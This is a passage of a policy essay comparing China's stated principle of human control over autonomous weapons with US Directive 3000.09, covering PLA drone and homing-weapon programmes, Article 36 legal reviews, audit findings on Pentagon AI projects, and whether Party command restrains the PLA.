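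"Autonomous" is an especially ambiguous word for aircraft. It may mean that the drone can take off, hold formation and land by itself, none of which requires it to choose a target. With the same airframe, a pilot in the accompanying jet could assign each target and approve each shot, or could order the drone to attack anything hostile in a given area. Only a realistic test or the software itself would show which the PLA intends, and a crew could presumably switch between the two.

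**Homing missiles and torpedoes.** Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA has also asked for AI to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and help torpedoes home in on their targets. These weapons have long steered themselves in the last stage of an attack. The requested AI would improve how they recognize targets, which could reduce mistakes.

With homing weapons, a person usually chooses the target or the area before launch. Some torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew steer or stop them, and some missiles have a data link, but many homing weapons cannot be recalled. China says that an acceptable autonomous weapon must let people suspend it at any time. Applied literally to homing weapons, this requirement would rule out much of what every large navy carries. China presumably does not count most of them as autonomous weapons, but it has not said where it draws the line.

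The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, but exported Chinese weapons provide some evidence from combat. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have used Chinese armed drones in Yemen and Libya, where crews on the ground flew them by remote control. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling other drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Such advertisements do not show that any buyer used the drones that way, and foreign buyers' practice does not show what orders the PLA gives its own forces.

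### How the United States turns judgement into duties

A principle such as human control affects a weapon only if someone is required to apply it. The clearest published example of such a requirement is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version.

The directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whether or not the weapon is unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is vague, like China's, and does not require a person to approve each attack, but the directive attaches procedures to it.

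| | US directive (2023) | China's papers of 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Human control, with the ability to suspend the weapon at any time |
| Approval | Named senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | Each country chooses its own measures |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy that adapts; new tests after significant changes | General calls to manage risk |
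| Operators | Training, clear displays, and procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Training, with no detail |
| If the weapon cannot stay within its limits | It ends the attack or asks an operator | People should be able to suspend it |
| Exceptions | Some defensive systems skip the senior review; a deputy secretary can waive it in urgent need | Not stated |

As written, China's standard is stricter than the American one, because it says a weapon is acceptable only if people can always suspend it. The American procedure is much more specific, and an official who skipped a required review would be breaking a written rule.

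China's papers and the directive are also different kinds of document, since the papers are proposals to other governments and the directive is an order within one defence department. The Central Military Commission publishes few of its regulations, so the PLA may have its own unpublished rules on approval, testing and training.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the American directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Adevărul reports that no new version was public at the end of September. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum says the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

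Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for a narrower update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

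Written rules do not guarantee that anyone follows them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of principles for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

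The sample is too small to represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon is also working to a short deadline. It wants a new command for autonomous weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The legal review of new weapons

China has one relevant duty under a binding treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, although its own policy requires legal reviews.

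In a typical review, lawyers and engineers first establish what the weapon does and how the armed forces intend to use it. They then check whether a treaty bans it outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians. If the weapon is lawful only in some settings, the review should lead to limits on its use, such as a ban on launching it near a town.

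Autonomy makes the engineers' part much harder. If testers show a loitering munition 300 civilian lorries and it attacks none of them, they can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is no higher than 1%. That result holds only for similar lorries, weather and surroundings. If the manufacturer later updates the recognition software, the old tests may be of little use in judging the new version.

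Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews or let anyone inspect them. Gerald Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that China reveals very little about its review process, so outsiders have to rely on China's own assessment. China criticised reliance on national reviews in 2016, but its 2022 proposal relied on national measures.

### Whether the position constrains the PLA

Critics say China gives up nothing by taking this position. Mako calls it comfortable and low-risk, since the ban would not cover many systems China is developing. Their argument is persuasive about the ban, because the PLA probably has little use for weapons that nobody can control.

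Keeping the broader promise of human control could require China to give up more military capability. If China applied its 2022 wording to the PLA, it could not field a swarm that keeps attacking after losing contact with its operators, even though such a swarm would be more useful under heavy jamming. The procurement studies and the parade do not show that China has broken this promise, because they do not indicate whether the PLA builds a recall function into every drone. The wording is open to so many readings that very little evidence could count as a breach, which is a good reason to expect little restraint from it.

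Defenders can reply, with some truth, that all military powers keep such matters secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the Pentagon reluctant to discuss its own reviews of autonomous weapons. No government could publish a weapon's weaknesses without helping its enemies.

A country can keep the details of a weapon secret and still publish the rules that govern it. The United States has published who must approve an autonomous weapon, and a senator and government auditors have questioned the Pentagon in public. If the revised directive drops a safeguard and the Pentagon publishes it, critics can compare it with the earlier version. China could name the PLA office that approves autonomous weapons, or say what its drones must do when they lose contact, without revealing how well any of them works. China has no independent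 legislature or auditor that could make it do so.

The other reply is that Chinese leaders would keep control of military AI even without a treaty. The Party regards command of the armed forces as essential to its survival, and a machine that starts a fight without orders threatens that command just as a disobedient general would. This gives Beijing a stronger and more lasting motive than a diplomatic statement does. Articles in the *PLA Daily* rarely make this argument. In Lim's collection, operational arguments for the commander's authority outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one, though he cautions that operational language can also serve a political purpose.

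But the Party's wish for control may also give it a reason to use machines. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and that such systems can centralise command. A leader who distrusts his generals might prefer software that carries out instructions exactly. Xi has removed many of his generals. Lim notes that by August 2026 only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by an officer who had never commanded troops in the field.

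The purges could also make the software worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and a system that plans from their reports will overestimate it too. Targeting software that uses cameras and sonar is much less exposed to this problem. Military rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results, so the leadership knows about the false reports. But Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connected pressure on officers to bad data in military AI. The connection may be too dangerous to print, or the newspaper's writers may not have noticed it.

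Party command is therefore a good reason to expect tight control over decisions that could start or widen a war. It is a much weaker reason to expect tight control over individual attacks within a war the leadership has already ordered. A commander in Beijing may care a great deal about whether a swarm takes off but very little about whether an operator checks each lorry it strikes, even though international humanitarian law protects the people inside.
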